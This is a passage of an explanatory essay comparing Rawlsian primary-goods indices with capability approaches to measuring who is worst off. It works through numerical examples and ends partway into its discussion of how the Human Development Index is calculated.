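In his later writing, Rawls answered that the index could include leisure. If a standard working day is eight hours, a person who does no work has eight more hours of leisure than a full-time worker. Rawls proposed treating those extra hours as worth the same as the index of the least advantaged people who work a full day. If those people earn 20,000, the surfer has no income but 20,000 worth of leisure, which puts him level with them and gives him no claim to their support.

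Rawls's proposal covers people who do no work but is easy to extend to part-time workers. Lena packs parcels for a full day, 2,000 hours a year, and earns 20,000. Tim does the same job for half the hours but earns 15,000, because he packs 30 parcels an hour and she packs 20. At Rawls's rate, Tim's four extra hours of leisure a day are worth 10,000.

| Measure | Lena | Tim | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
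| Income | 20,000 | 15,000 | Lena |
| Income plus extra leisure | 20,000 | 25,000 | Tim |
| Income per hour | 10 | 15 | Tim |
| Income per parcel | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

Pogge describes the difference principle as comparing the "work-pay packages" available to people. That reading favours the second and third rows, since Tim could earn 30,000 if he worked Lena's hours, and she has no such option. The last row measures income by contribution, so the two workers come out equal even though Lena has to work 50% longer than Tim for the same money. If she is slower because she has less natural ability, this is the wrong measure for Rawls. He holds that nobody deserves greater natural capacities, and he wants the difference principle to govern the advantages people gain from them.

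The leisure adjustment makes the index harder to verify publicly. It makes sense for someone who could work but prefers not to. But a laid-off packer who can't find a job also has eight extra hours a day, and it would be perverse to count those hours as worth 20,000. An office that applied the adjustment would therefore have to find out why each person was not working, which is much harder to check than a payslip.

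### Nussbaum's criticism

In her writing on disability and justice, Nussbaum objects that Rawls ends up ranking people by income and wealth alone. She thinks he does so because the difference principle requires a definite ranking, which a longer list of goods would not provide. Like Sen, she would compare people's capabilities instead.

She is right about how Rawls usually proceeds. In a later restatement of his theory, he says that in the simplest form of the principle, the least advantaged are those with the lowest income and wealth among citizens who share equal liberties and fair opportunities. Both working definitions of this group in *A Theory of Justice* also use income and wealth.

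But Rawls never made income and wealth his official measure. The restatement lists all five kinds of primary goods, including authority and the social bases of self-respect. It also allows for other positions. If a society gives men greater basic rights than women, Rawls requires it to justify the inequality from the women's point of view, whatever the women earn. He justifies relying on income by assuming that it goes together with authority. If that factual assumption turned out to be false, he would have to put authority back into the index.

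Nussbaum's explanation still has some force, because Rawls does say that a theory must be "coherent and manageable", and he never shows how to put authority or self-respect back into the index. Pogge suggests including self-respect by treating a person's income relative to the median as one of its social bases. This would bring in something that matters to people's standing, but only by adding another income figure.

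### What an index can and cannot do

Economists doubted from the start that Rawls's index was easier to build than a measure of happiness. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1973 remark that if there is more than one primary good, finding a common scale for the goods is in principle as difficult as comparing people's welfare.

Arrow's own field, social choice theory, gives a reason to think so. His theorem shows that when voters each rank three or more options, the only way to combine their rankings into one while satisfying a few modest conditions is to always follow a single voter. An index of primary goods must also combine rankings, with goods in place of voters, such as a ranking of the occupations by income and a different one by authority. Charles Plott published an impossibility result about Rawls's theory in 1978. In 1988 Douglas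 Blair worked out which indices are consistent with Rawls's analysis and found only simple, unattractive ones, which give the goods radically unequal importance.

Such a result could arise if a good can only be ranked. If the authority scores of 2, 5 and 8 mean only that packers have the least authority and managers the most, then scores of 2, 3 and 8 would represent the ranking equally well. With each point worth 2,000, the first set makes packers the worst off, with 30,000 against the aides' 32,000. The second set makes aides the worst off, with 28,000 against the packers' 30,000. An index that ranks people by authority first, and by income only to break ties, avoids this problem because it puts packers last under either set. But it would rank a millionaire with slightly less authority than an aide below the aide. Rawls accepts this kind of strict priority for basic liberties, but it is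 much less appealing for authority at work.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, replaces the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities. He argues that this version of the difference principle fits much of what Rawls says. In the example, a partial ordering could place managers above the other two groups and leave packers and aides uncompared. A reform that helped both packers and aides would then be an improvement. But the ordering would not settle whether to help packers at the expense of aides, which is the kind of conflict where a government most wants an answer.

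When people have different preferences, as when Mia cares mostly about money and Noor mostly about authority, even dominance conflicts with the idea that a person is better off with whichever bundle of goods she herself prefers. Fleurbaey proves this and credits Gibbard and others with noticing the problem earlier.

1. Mia with 25,000 and authority 8 is better off than Noor with 24,000 and authority 7, by dominance.
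2. Noor is better off with 24,000 and authority 7 than with 31,000 and authority 3, because she prefers it.
3. Noor with 31,000 and authority 3 is better off than Mia with 30,000 and authority 2, by dominance.
4. Mia is better off with 30,000 and authority 2 than with 25,000 and authority 8, because she prefers it.

The four steps form a cycle that starts and ends with Mia at 25,000 and authority 8. So no index can satisfy dominance in every case and also be consistent with everyone's preferences, unless people agree on how to rank the bundles. The earlier ranking of Cem below Ana and Ben relied on dominance, so someone who puts preferences first could dispute it.

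The same tension underlies a dilemma that Fleurbaey takes from the philosopher Richard Arneson. If the index uses the same weights for everyone, people with unusual preferences can complain that the state is judging their lives by someone else's idea of a good life. If the weights follow each person's preferences, the index seems to become a measure of welfare, which Rawls wanted to avoid.

Fleurbaey thinks a reference bundle, say 40,000 and authority 5, can solve this problem. Each person's score is the fraction of that bundle she would find exactly as good as what she has, so someone who would find 80 percent of it just as good scores 0.8. This respects each person's preferences without comparing how happy people are. However, the official must now find out what people prefer, and somebody has to choose the reference bundle.

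Rawls probably would not have minded the last point. In his 1982 essay *Social unity and primary goods*, he denied that the index was meant to measure a psychological quantity accurately, and called it "a moral and practical problem". That is a fair answer to someone who thinks there must be one true set of weights, but it doesn't help an official who has to choose between packers and aides.

In *Rawls' indexing problem*, the philosopher Thomas Ferretti (2017) tries to guide that official. He starts from the idea that primary goods have diminishing returns, so the less people have of one good, the more they need of another to make up for losing some of the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a position is its income multiplied by its authority score. A care aide with an income of 22,000 and an authority score of 5 would need another 5,500 to make up for losing one point of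 authority. Losing a second point would require about another 9,200, a third about 18,300 and a fourth 55,000.

Ferretti (2022), in *Measuring freedom*, distinguishes acceptable substitutions from feasible ones. An employer might manage the first 5,500 but not the last 55,000. He concludes that the best position for the least well-off will probably have a balanced combination of goods, although he says that this needs more empirical work. The advice is useful without exact weights because it counts against buying off powerless workers with slightly higher pay. But it doesn't determine whether packers or aides come first, and it depends on amounts of authority being meaningful, which the results about rankings call into question.

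### Where the least advantaged group ends

Even if every person had an agreed index score, what the difference principle requires would still depend on how many people count as least advantaged. Most interpreters take the principle to be about the single worst-off person. In *Who are the least advantaged?*, Bertil Tungodden and Peter Vallentyne point out that Rawls had a larger group in mind and was willing to trade gains and losses within it.

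Rawls suggests defining the least advantaged group as either everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. The second definition can leave the group empty. For example, half the median income of Ana, Ben and Cem is 15,000, and none of them has an income below that. Rawls concedes that any definition will be somewhat ad hoc.

Tungodden and Vallentyne show that the definition of the worst-off group can affect which society counts as more just. For example, three people might have scores of 1, 10 and 10 in one society and 2, 9 and 9 in another. If the worst-off group is everyone below a fixed score of 10, and benefits count only up to that score, the totals are 21 and 20. The first society is more just by this standard, although its worst-off person has less.

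Fixed cutoffs are unusual, though, and the common relative ones have a surprising effect. Suppose the group is everyone below the average, and that gains to the group have absolute priority over gains to others. In each of these societies only the first person is below the average:

| Society | Scores |
|---|---|
| X | 2, 3, 4 |
| Y | 1.5, 2, 2 |
| Z | 1, 99, 99 |

X is more just than Y because the first person is better off in it. Y is more just than Z for the same reason, and the enormous losses to the other two people don't count because neither is in the group. Z therefore can't be more just than X without making the ranking circular. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that this holds generally for cutoffs at or below the mean or the median. As long as the worst-off people are in the group, the principle can never rank a society higher if its worst-off person has less, so the definition rules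 out the trade-offs within the group that it was supposed to allow.

The authors think it is better to set the cutoff some distance above the worst-off person's score. With a distance of 5, and each score counted only up to the cutoff, scores of 1, 5 and 10 total 12, while scores of 2, 2 and 10 total 11, so the first society ranks higher. This allows trade-offs, but it uses a different cutoff for each society. When they used the same cutoff for both societies in a comparison, which they find more natural, their rule produced circular rankings. They could not establish whether some other rule would avoid them.

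These results also affect how much information the index must contain. Rawls says that once we know who the least advantaged are, it doesn't matter how far behind they are, so we need only a ranking. That is true of the choice between economies B and C, which requires knowing only that 26,000 is more than 24,000. But adding up benefits within a group requires knowing the sizes of gains and losses. If Rawls wants the principle to apply to a group, Pogge is right that a ranking isn't enough.

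### Publicity when the weights are a matter of judgement

Rawls uses primary goods mainly because he thinks citizens who disagree about what makes a life go well could still agree to compare their situations by things they all normally need. He thinks this is the most feasible way to get a "publicly recognized objective and common measure".

Rawls later stressed that primary goods are features of people's circumstances that others can observe. This is why his list includes the social bases of self-respect and not self-respect itself. Anyone can check whether the law gives Cem the same rights as other citizens, but not how confident he feels.

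Most of this argument holds despite the indexing problem. Pay scales, legal rights and many of the powers that go with a job are on record. Outsiders can also check any ranking in which one group has more of every good. Scoring authority from 0 to 10 takes some judgement, but people who know the jobs would probably agree that packers have less authority than aides.

The argument fails if officials choose the weights case by case. One official may treat a point of authority as worth 1,000 and another as worth 2,000. They will then reach opposite conclusions about packers and aides, and a citizen with all the records couldn't show that either was wrong. Rawls objects to utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce the greatest total happiness, partly because comparisons of utility "cannot be left to our unguided intuition", but two pages later he appeals to intuitive estimates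 of the index.

A legislature could solve much of this problem by fixing the weights in advance. If it valued a point of authority at 1,500, packers would score 29,000 and aides 29,500, and anyone could confirm that the packers were worse off. The measure would then satisfy publicity, but an aide who thought a point of authority was worth only 1,000 would still reject the ranking, so the measure would not secure the agreement Rawls hoped for. Rawls later accepted that it is much easier to tell whether a society secures the basic liberties than whether it satisfies the difference principle, which was one of his reasons for leaving the difference principle out of the constitution.

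## Capabilities ranked without agreed weights

A legislature can get a complete ranking by fixing the relative weights of pay and authority, but anyone who would have chosen different weights has a reason to reject the ranking. Sen instead ranks one person as worse off than another only if every acceptable set of weights gives that result, and he leaves other pairs unranked. He also measures what people can do and be, rather than goods such as income.

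### Functionings and capabilities

A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, such as being well nourished, whether or not the person takes it. Someone who fasts for religious reasons may be as badly nourished as someone who can't afford food, but the person who fasts could eat, a capability the other person lacks.

The opportunity has to be more than legal permission. In *Capabilities versus Resources*, Kelleher (2013) contrasts an effective ability with a merely formal one, which people have as long as no law stops them. Suppose again that Ben uses a wheelchair. No law keeps him off the train, but if the station has only stairs, he doesn't have the capability to take it.

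Functionings lie between goods and feelings. Bread is a good, being nourished is a functioning, and enjoying the bread is a feeling. Lundgard mentions that Cohen nicknamed functionings "midfare" for this reason. A measure of functionings counts a sick person as lacking health even if he is cheerful about it.

Listing capabilities one at a time can be misleading, because achieving one functioning may use up the means to achieve another. Suppose Ben can afford either a treatment for his pain or an adapted car. He could be free of pain or he could get around, but not both. Sen therefore represents a person's capability as a set of combinations, each made up of functionings that the person could have at the same time. Chamberlain (2021) warns in *The Capabilities Approach to Well-being* that practitioners who cite Sen often depart from this structure and may end up measuring something else.

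The figures for Ana, Ben and Cem are also loose measures of capability, because a health score describes a functioning and income is only a means to functionings. But two figures per person are enough to show how Sen deals with weights.

### Nussbaum's case against a single standard

Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes bodily health, bodily integrity, political participation and being able to feel justified anger. She thinks these are valuable in different ways, so no single quantity can measure them all. In a passage that Lundgard quotes, she calls the goods to be distributed "plural and not single".

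If she is right, plenty of one capability doesn't make up for the lack of another. A city can't answer complaints about sexual violence by pointing to its excellent schools. In an index that covers both, however, enough extra points for schooling will cancel the points lost to violence.

Chamberlain discusses Nussbaum's writing on tragic trade-offs. Suppose a poor country can pay for either clinics or schools, and it sensibly chooses clinics. The children who get no schooling have still lost something they were entitled to, but an index would show only a net gain.

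Nussbaum's main purpose doesn't require ranking people. *Martha Nussbaum's Creating Capabilities* (2011) reports that she separates two uses of the approach: her theory of social justice and the comparison of quality of life, which she associates with Sen. Her theory requires a state to secure each capability for each citizen up to a minimum level. Nussbaum (2014) compares the demands of her list to those of a well-written constitution, which are hard but not impossible to meet, and adds that no nation fully meets either. A court hearing a complaint about an unfair trial doesn't consider whether the defendant enjoyed extra freedom of speech, and an official can likewise check each capability on the list against its minimum without weights.

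But the list doesn't rank two people who fall below different minimums. Sen wants to make such comparisons where possible. According to Chamberlain, Sen too describes capabilities as irreducibly diverse, but he thinks people can often compare them well enough to make a hard choice. He allows that these comparisons may occasionally produce a complete ranking, but he objects to procedures that guarantee one by trading capabilities off in every case.

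### What every acceptable set of weights agrees on

Sen's method is easiest to follow with the index from the first section, which divides income by 50,000. This time *w* stands for the weight on health:

score = (1 − *w*) × (income ÷ 50,000) + *w* × health

The scaled incomes are 0.6 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and 0.5 for Cem, and their health scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The formula simplifies to 0.6 + 0.3*w* for Ana, 0.8 − 0.3*w* for Ben and 0.5 − 0.1*w* for Cem. Ana ranks above Ben when *w* exceeds one third.

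| Weight on health | Ana | Ben | Cem | Ana's lead over Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

Suppose a town's residents can't agree on *w*, but all accept that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Ana is ahead of Ben, and Ben is ahead of Cem, at both ends of that range. Each score changes in a straight line as *w* changes, so the order is the same everywhere in between. The residents can therefore rank all three people without agreeing on the weights.

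If some residents make a reasonable case for a weight of 0.2, the town can no longer rank Ana and Ben, though Cem is still last. If every weight from 0 to 1 is acceptable, the town can rank people only by dominance, which conflicts with people's own preferences. If only one weight is acceptable, the method becomes an ordinary composite index. The number of pairs it ranks therefore depends on which weights count as acceptable, and someone has to decide that. For example, the town couldn't rank Ana above Ben if it accepted the view of a miser who gives health no weight, and arithmetic can't settle whether it should accept his view.

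Agreeing on exchange rates between health and income would be safer, because the weight at which Ana passes Ben depends on how incomes are scaled. With the scale used here, the range of weights means that a tenth of a point of health is worth between about 3,300 and 7,500 of yearly income. Ana has four tenths more health than Ben and 10,000 less income, so however incomes are scaled, she is better off if a tenth is worth more than 2,500.

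In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen gives two reasons for accepting incomplete rankings. First, an idea such as well-being may be too ambiguous for every pair of lives to have a correct order, in which case a complete ranking would be more precise than the idea itself. Second, even if a correct order exists, we can rank the clear cases before resolving the unclear ones. In *The Idea of Justice*, he similarly argues that people who would never agree on what a perfectly just society looks like can still agree that slavery is unjust and should end.

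### What a payment requires

Pogge accepts that agreement on a range of weights may be enough to rank many pairs of people. But he finds this unhelpful for designing institutions, because they have to determine how much each person should get or pay. He says this requires "a complete interval ranking".

Suppose the town wants to pay Ben and Cem enough to bring them level with Ana.

| Weight on health | Payment to Ben | Payment to Cem | Total |
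|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3,300 | 21,700 | 25,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.6 | 20,000 | 42,500 | 62,500 |

Everyone agrees that Ben is worse off than Ana, but the payment that would make up for it varies sixfold depending on the weight. To set the payment, the town would have to rank Ben against Ana at every income he might end up with, which it can't do with a range of weights. If he got 10,000, for example, he would be ahead of her at a weight of 0.4 and behind her at 0.6. If the town instead divided a fixed fund in proportion to how far each man trails Ana, Ben's share could be anything from 13 to 32 percent. Pogge is right that a range of weights doesn't determine either the payment or the shares.

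Pogge insists on precision because other people have to bear the burden. In one example, a man in a harsh environment needs 50 percent more food than each of his five companions because of his metabolism. Producing the extra food takes six hours of work, so he tells the others that each of them owes him an extra hour a day. Pogge thinks decent people would help, but he doubts that the man can demand their help as a matter of justice.

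Kelleher illustrates this reasoning with an example adapted from Sen. Three children have worked for months to make one flute, and only Anne can play it. It seems fair for them to have equal time with it, even though Anne will get more out of her turn. If a society's income is likewise the joint product of its members, they may have a claim to shares of the product rather than to equal benefit from it. Kelleher thinks this captures a real part of justice, but it doesn't show that other considerations, such as whether people can take part in self-government, are irrelevant.

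Kelleher also doubts that principles of justice must be as precise as Pogge wants. Almost everyone thinks that a just state protects people from dangerous drivers, and states ban drunk driving even though there is no sharp line between its risks and those of driving sober. The comparison is a good one because many of these laws set an exact limit for blood alcohol, though nobody believes that justice requires that exact figure. The town could similarly pay Ben 10,000 and defend the figure as within the agreed range, which would make its law exact even if its theory of justice was not. But this defence would work equally well for 4,000 or 19,000, so the theory gives the town little guidance on how much to pay.

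Sen would leave much of the remaining choice to public discussion. Pogge agrees that no one person, "however eminent", should dictate a standard of justice, but he doesn't see why that should stop Sen from proposing one for others to discuss. He complains that Sen has so far mainly offered "a new language". That seems too harsh on the method, which did rank Ana and Ben, but it is a reasonable complaint about the list and the range of weights, which the method takes as inputs and Sen leaves to others.

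### Official rankings of people's endowments

Pogge's other main objection is that a state that compensates people for poor natural endowments, such as weak health or low intelligence, has to treat some citizens as naturally inferior to others. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the weights.

Pogge contrasts two ways to think about natural differences, as horizontal or as vertical. Eye colour is a horizontal difference, because brown eyes are neither better nor worse than green. Memory is a vertical one, because a good memory is better than a bad one. People can accept many vertical differences and still think of one another as equally well endowed overall, since they have no agreed way to weigh acne against melancholy or a good memory against good teeth. They also tend to value what they have. Musical people, for example, value being musical highly. Pogge thinks this helps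 to support democratic equality.

In Pogge's view, a claim to compensation upsets this. The people who would pay have limitations of their own, so a woman who can't walk must say that hers outweigh theirs and that she is worse endowed overall. Many disability groups refuse to say this because they fear it will be used against them in other decisions, such as whether to ration medical care by expected quality of life. Pogge also asks whether Stephen Hawking, who had a severe motor neuron disease, was really worse endowed than most people, and whether justice required taxing labourers and clerks to pay for his mobility.

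This is a good reason not to publish a single score for each person's natural gifts. It is a weaker objection to ranking Ana above Ben, because that ranking compares how their lives are going, not their talents. An office could also pay for Ben's wheelchair because he needs one to get about, just as public health services treat broken legs without grading the patients. Pogge would reply that the office still has to explain why taxpayers owe Ben a wheelchair but don't owe a shy man singing lessons. The office could answer that getting about matters more than singing, without judging which man is better endowed overall.

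Pogge overstates the difference when he concludes that only a resource measure avoids such stigma altogether. Jonathan Wolff pointed out in 1998 that unemployed people are humiliated when they must prove that nobody will hire them to get benefits. People who apply for help because their income is low may feel a similar humiliation.

### The threshold of equal citizenship

Anderson accused rival theories of stigmatising people before Pogge made the same charge against the capability approach. She imagined the insulting letters a state would send if it compensated people for bad luck in their abilities. Her own theory requires much less than equality in every capability. It entitles people to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to function as equal citizens in a democracy. According to Kelleher, these include knowing one's options, being able to deliberate about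 them and having the confidence to judge for oneself. Once people have enough of these capabilities, remaining inequalities in capability give nobody a claim to compensation.

This greatly reduces the need for weights. Suppose Ben can't attend council meetings because the chamber is up a flight of stairs, and Cem can't follow them because he reads too poorly to use the papers. The council can install a lift for Ben and pay for lessons for Cem without deciding which of them is worse off. A builder and a teacher can quote the prices. The sixfold range of payments doesn't arise, because nobody has to estimate how much money would make up for bad health. The council needs to compare the two men only if it can't afford both remedies.

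Anderson also objects that giving people more resources doesn't remedy stigma or shunning, or make others take everyone's speech equally seriously. If the other residents laugh whenever Ben speaks at a meeting, a grant and a lift will get him into the room without making him an equal there. Measuring whether he can take part without shame won't automatically fix this, but it will show the council that the problem remains.

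Pogge shares much of Anderson's concern about discrimination, but he thinks her view is open to the same charge she makes against others. He argues that a state still calls someone deficient if it gives him a free wheelchair because he would otherwise be less than an equal citizen. Anderson has also suggested that plastic surgery might be the best available help for people whom others exclude for their looks. Pogge imagines her state sending its own letters, addressed "Dear Naturally Disfavored".

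The surgery example is awkward for Anderson, since it responds to a prejudice by operating on the people who suffer from it. The lift is a much better case for her, because it changes the building and the council can explain it by saying that citizens must be able to reach the chamber. Anderson's focus on citizenship also gives officials no reason to grade people's musical talent.

Trying to bring everyone up to a threshold can also be very expensive. Some people will remain below it whatever the state does, and Pogge argues that capability theories would then require more and more spending on them as long as it did some good. He adds that defenders of these theories rarely explain who should pay. Kelleher agrees that Anderson and Nussbaum leave this question open for too long, but finds an answer in Sen's work on human rights. Sen distinguishes a duty to give reasonable consideration to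 people's needs from an absolute duty to meet them. A society might do its duty to a severely disabled citizen by making a serious effort, even if she remained below the threshold. This limits the cost but brings back some of the vagueness, because people will disagree about how much effort is enough.

### Information and privacy

Capabilities are harder to observe than goods because they include things that people could do but don't. In Pogge's example, an employer may be able to see that a woman produces $20 worth of goods an hour. That could be half of what she is capable of or only a fifth, depending on her talents and on what other jobs she could do. If her pay depended on the answer, she would also have a reason to hide her talents. Pogge is discussing whether pay should reflect ability, but anyone who tries to measure opportunities directly will have the same trouble.

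Some information about people's capabilities is private. Nussbaum's list, for instance, includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction, and few people would want a benefits office to ask about them. The philosopher Erin Kelly argues that justice needs a public standard that applies consistently to different groups.

Kelly (2010), in *Equal opportunity, unequal capability*, adds that a theory based on primary goods avoids comparing how well people live, and that Rawls already allows adjustments for cases such as medical problems and learning disabilities. She thinks the dispute is overblown if capability theorists only want distribution to respond to special needs. But these adjustments reduce the theory's privacy advantage, since an office that makes them has to see people's medical records.

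Much of the relevant information is public. Lundgard suggests judging people's capability to move about freely by several indicators, such as whether public spaces have wheelchair access and whether public transport is widely available. Anyone can check whether a station has a lift. Because these facts describe places, they can show that wheelchair users in a town lack an opportunity without identifying them. They are less useful for deciding what a particular person should get, since two wheelchair users in the same town may differ in how much pain they have and how much help they get from relatives.

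*Egalitarian justice and interpersonal comparison* concludes that the choice between capabilities and resources depends on how important it is to accommodate reasonable disagreement about values and to identify inequality in a way the public can verify. These aims conflict less than they seem to if people agree on which barriers matter, because they can then verify those barriers.

### Giving up some publicity

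Critics say that capability measures aren't public enough. One reply, from the philosopher Richard Arneson, is that we may have to accept less publicity. *Two cheers for capabilities* (Arneson 2010) starts from the need for a standard for distinguishing better-off people from worse-off ones. On Lundgard's account, Arneson thinks it is better to accept a measure that is somewhat harder to check if a fully checkable one leads to worse lives.

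Suppose a town can either pay every disabled resident 5,000 or let social workers adjust the sum after visiting each home. Outsiders can check the flat payment, but it will be too much for some people and too little for others. The social workers may come closer to what each person needs, but nobody else can confirm their judgements. Arneson's argument favours the visits if they do improve people's lives.

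But the town would have to know that they do. Without some check, residents can't tell a perceptive social worker from one who favours her friends. Lundgard reports Arneson's own warning that inscrutable measures can become a source of injustice when they hinder oversight. So the case for relaxing publicity is strongest where the results can be checked another way, such as through appeals or a second visit to a sample of homes.

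The other reply is that a measure can be public because people chose it together. Sen, in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, holds that capabilities depend on public reasoning, and that impartial reasoning can't be confined to one nation. Lundgard outlines a procedure in which the people affected select the capabilities that matter in a given setting and then choose indicators for each one. The resulting measure can include testimony as well as numbers. Lundgard doesn't want simple majority rule, because a majority might leave out something that matters mainly to a few, such as signs in braille.

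A list that people have chosen together is easier to understand and has a better claim to their acceptance than one that an expert hands down. But its results can still be hard to check. Residents may vote unanimously to include freedom from pain and still have no way to confirm how much pain Cem is in. They could also vote on the weights. A weight of 0.5 would give exact payments of 10,000 and 30,000, but residents would then be using a composite index. Chamberlain thinks that an index which always trades capabilities off no longer measures what Sen and Nussbaum mean by capabilities, though it may still be useful as a rough guide.

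### Uses that don't need a complete ranking

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different uses in mind for the capability approach. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and theories of justice* argues that many philosophers mistakenly treat the approach as a theory of justice, when developing such a theory is only one of its purposes.

Pogge himself finds two uses for lists of capabilities. They can help people think of all the things a good society should provide, from a school curriculum to well-organised workplaces. They can also expose mistakes in a resource measure. Suppose a survey finds malnourished people whose incomes are above the poverty line. Researchers can look for the mistake without weighing nutrition against anything else. If the malnourished people are concentrated in certain countries, the method of converting the line between currencies may be wrong. If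 most of them are girls and women, families probably aren't sharing their resources equally. If there is no such pattern, the line may be too low.

Public services often need to consider only one capability at a time, and Anderson thinks capabilities are well suited to guiding health care and education. A school can identify and help its weakest readers without knowing whether they are worse off overall than pupils who read well but go hungry.

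Sen uses a parable to argue for capabilities as a guide to individual choices. Annapurna has one job to offer, and three unemployed labourers want it. Dinu is the poorest, Bishanno is the unhappiest, and Rogini has a disease that she could use the pay to cure. Sen expects readers to favour Rogini. Pogge replies that one person's choice of whom to hire doesn't show how a state should design its taxes. Annapurna can look closely at three people and make one decision, while a tax office has to apply a rule to millions and work out how much each owes.

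Sen says that important freedoms to do with process, such as the right to a fair trial, don't fit the capability framework. A defendant whom a judge acquits on a whim is as free as one whom the judge acquits after a proper hearing, but the judge has still treated him badly. Valentini (2011), in a review of *Measuring Justice*, quotes Sen as denying that capabilities can replace the parts of Rawls's theory that deal with liberty and fair procedure. Sen proposes them only for comparing people's overall advantages, where Rawls uses his index of primary goods.

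### When disadvantages fall on the same people

In *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and the political theorist Avner de-Shalit argue that governments can often identify the worst off without agreed weights. They rely on clustering, the tendency of the same people to do badly in several dimensions. Someone who is poor, ill and isolated will be near the bottom under most reasonable weights, even if a few others do worse in one dimension.

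The effect shows up if Cem's health is 0.6 instead of 0.4, so that Ben no longer dominates him. Cem still has the lowest score as long as health counts for less than three quarters of the total. Now add a score for social ties:

| | Scaled income | Health | Social ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Cem | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Cem has the lowest income and by far the weakest ties. If every combination of the three weights is equally likely, he comes last under 95 percent of them, up from 75 percent with income and health alone. He avoids last place only if nearly all the weight is on health. If his score for ties were 0.9 instead, he would be behind Ben under fewer than 40 percent of the combinations. So adding a dimension can make it easier to find the worst off, when people who are behind in the other dimensions are behind in that one too.

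Wolff and de-Shalit also ask why disadvantages cluster. They call a disadvantage corrosive if it leads to others, as when someone loses his friends and then his health because he lost his job, and they call a functioning fertile if it helps to secure other functionings. A government could break up the clusters by finding and treating corrosive disadvantages, and it would have a reason to start with these even without knowing exactly how much each disadvantage matters.

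The argument depends on the facts in each society. A government that looks only for clusters will also pass over people like Ben, who has a good income but poor health and may need a good deal of help. Even when clustering shows that Cem should get the first grant, it doesn't determine how large the grant should be.

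## The Human Development Index and the United Nations dashboard of 2026

Health, income and schooling are as hard to combine for a country as they are for a person. Statisticians have mostly avoided this by comparing countries on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year, or gross national income (GNI), what its residents earn at home and abroad. Neither measures how long people live or whether they went to school. The United Nations has offered two remedies. Since 1990 it has published the Human Development Index (HDI), a composite index that combines health, education and income into one number. In May 2026 an expert group appointed by the Secretary-General proposed a dashboard instead, a list of 31 separate indicators with no overall score.

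### A number as crude as national income

The economist Mahbub ul Haq, a former finance minister of Pakistan, created the HDI for the first Human Development Report of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). He wanted it to rival national income, which governments usually used to judge their success. UNDP still introduces the index by saying that income is one of the things people may choose but "not the sum total of human endeavour".

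Sen worked with Haq, but he recalled in an essay for the 1999 report that he had at first doubted that one crude number could represent anything as complicated as human development. Haq answered that they needed "a measure of the same level of vulgarity as GNP" (gross national product, an older name for GNI), but one that reflected more of how people live. He expected readers to look respectfully at tables of separate figures and then go back to GNP when they wanted a summary. Sen came to agree. He thought the attention won by the crude index had brought readers to the more detailed material in the reports.

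This defends the index as a way to attract readers, but it doesn't show that the index's formula weighs health against income correctly.

### How the index works

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain the calculation. Statisticians first turn each indicator into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
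|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 |
| GNI per person | $100 | $75,000 |

Expected schooling is what a child starting school can look forward to under current patterns, while mean schooling is what adults have already had. The education score is the ordinary average of the two. For income, the statisticians take logarithms of all three figures before applying the formula, because they assume that each extra dollar does less to expand people's capabilities. The index is then the geometric mean of the three scores:

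HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

In Benin in 2023, life expectancy was 60.8 years, which gives a health score of 40.8 ÷ 65, or 0.628. Children could expect 10.4 years of school and adults had averaged 3.2, which gives an education score of 0.396. Income per person was $3,806, which gives an income score of 0.550. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root gives 0.515, which UNDP classes as low human development. The "medium" category starts at 0.550, "high" at 0.700 and "very high" at 0.800.

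Some of the limits are conventions. UNDP set the minimum life expectancy at 20 years because no country had a lower one in the twentieth century. It set the maximum at 85 as a realistic target, though Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino have already passed it. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to a country's score, and nine countries exceeded that limit in 2023.

Changing the maximum for health or income does not change the order of countries in the Human Development Index, apart from those at the ceiling, because in a geometric mean the change multiplies every other country's score by the same factor. In the index for Ana and Ben, by contrast, changing the figure that divides income could reverse their order. The minimums affect the order of countries, as well as the value the formula implies for a year of life.

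UNDP's *Documentation and downloads* includes worksheets with the formulas, so readers can check a country's HDI score by entering its four indicators. Checking the indicators themselves is harder because it means going back to censuses, household surveys and national accounts.

### Why the authors changed the average in 2010

Until 2010 the HDI was the ordinary average of its three scores. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 got 0.6, the same as a country with 0.6 on all three. Under the geometric mean, which replaced it, the uneven country gets about 0.545, the cube root of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3.

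The change also gave governments more reason to work on their weakest dimension. With the ordinary average, a gain of 0.1 in any dimension adds 0.033 to the index. With the geometric mean, raising the uneven country's lowest score from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts its index from 0.545 to 0.600, while raising its highest score from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts the index only to 0.565.

This only partly fits Nussbaum's view that plenty of one capability doesn't make up for the lack of another. A country can still offset poor health with more income, though the worse its health, the more income it needs to offset a further decline. Within education, the current formula uses the ordinary average, so a year of expected schooling can replace a fixed amount of mean schooling at any level. UNDP defends this on the grounds that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are trying to get every child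 into school.

### What the formula implies a year of life is worth

Any index that combines life expectancy with income implies a rate of exchange between them. This rate is the extra income needed to keep the score the same if life expectancy fell by a year.

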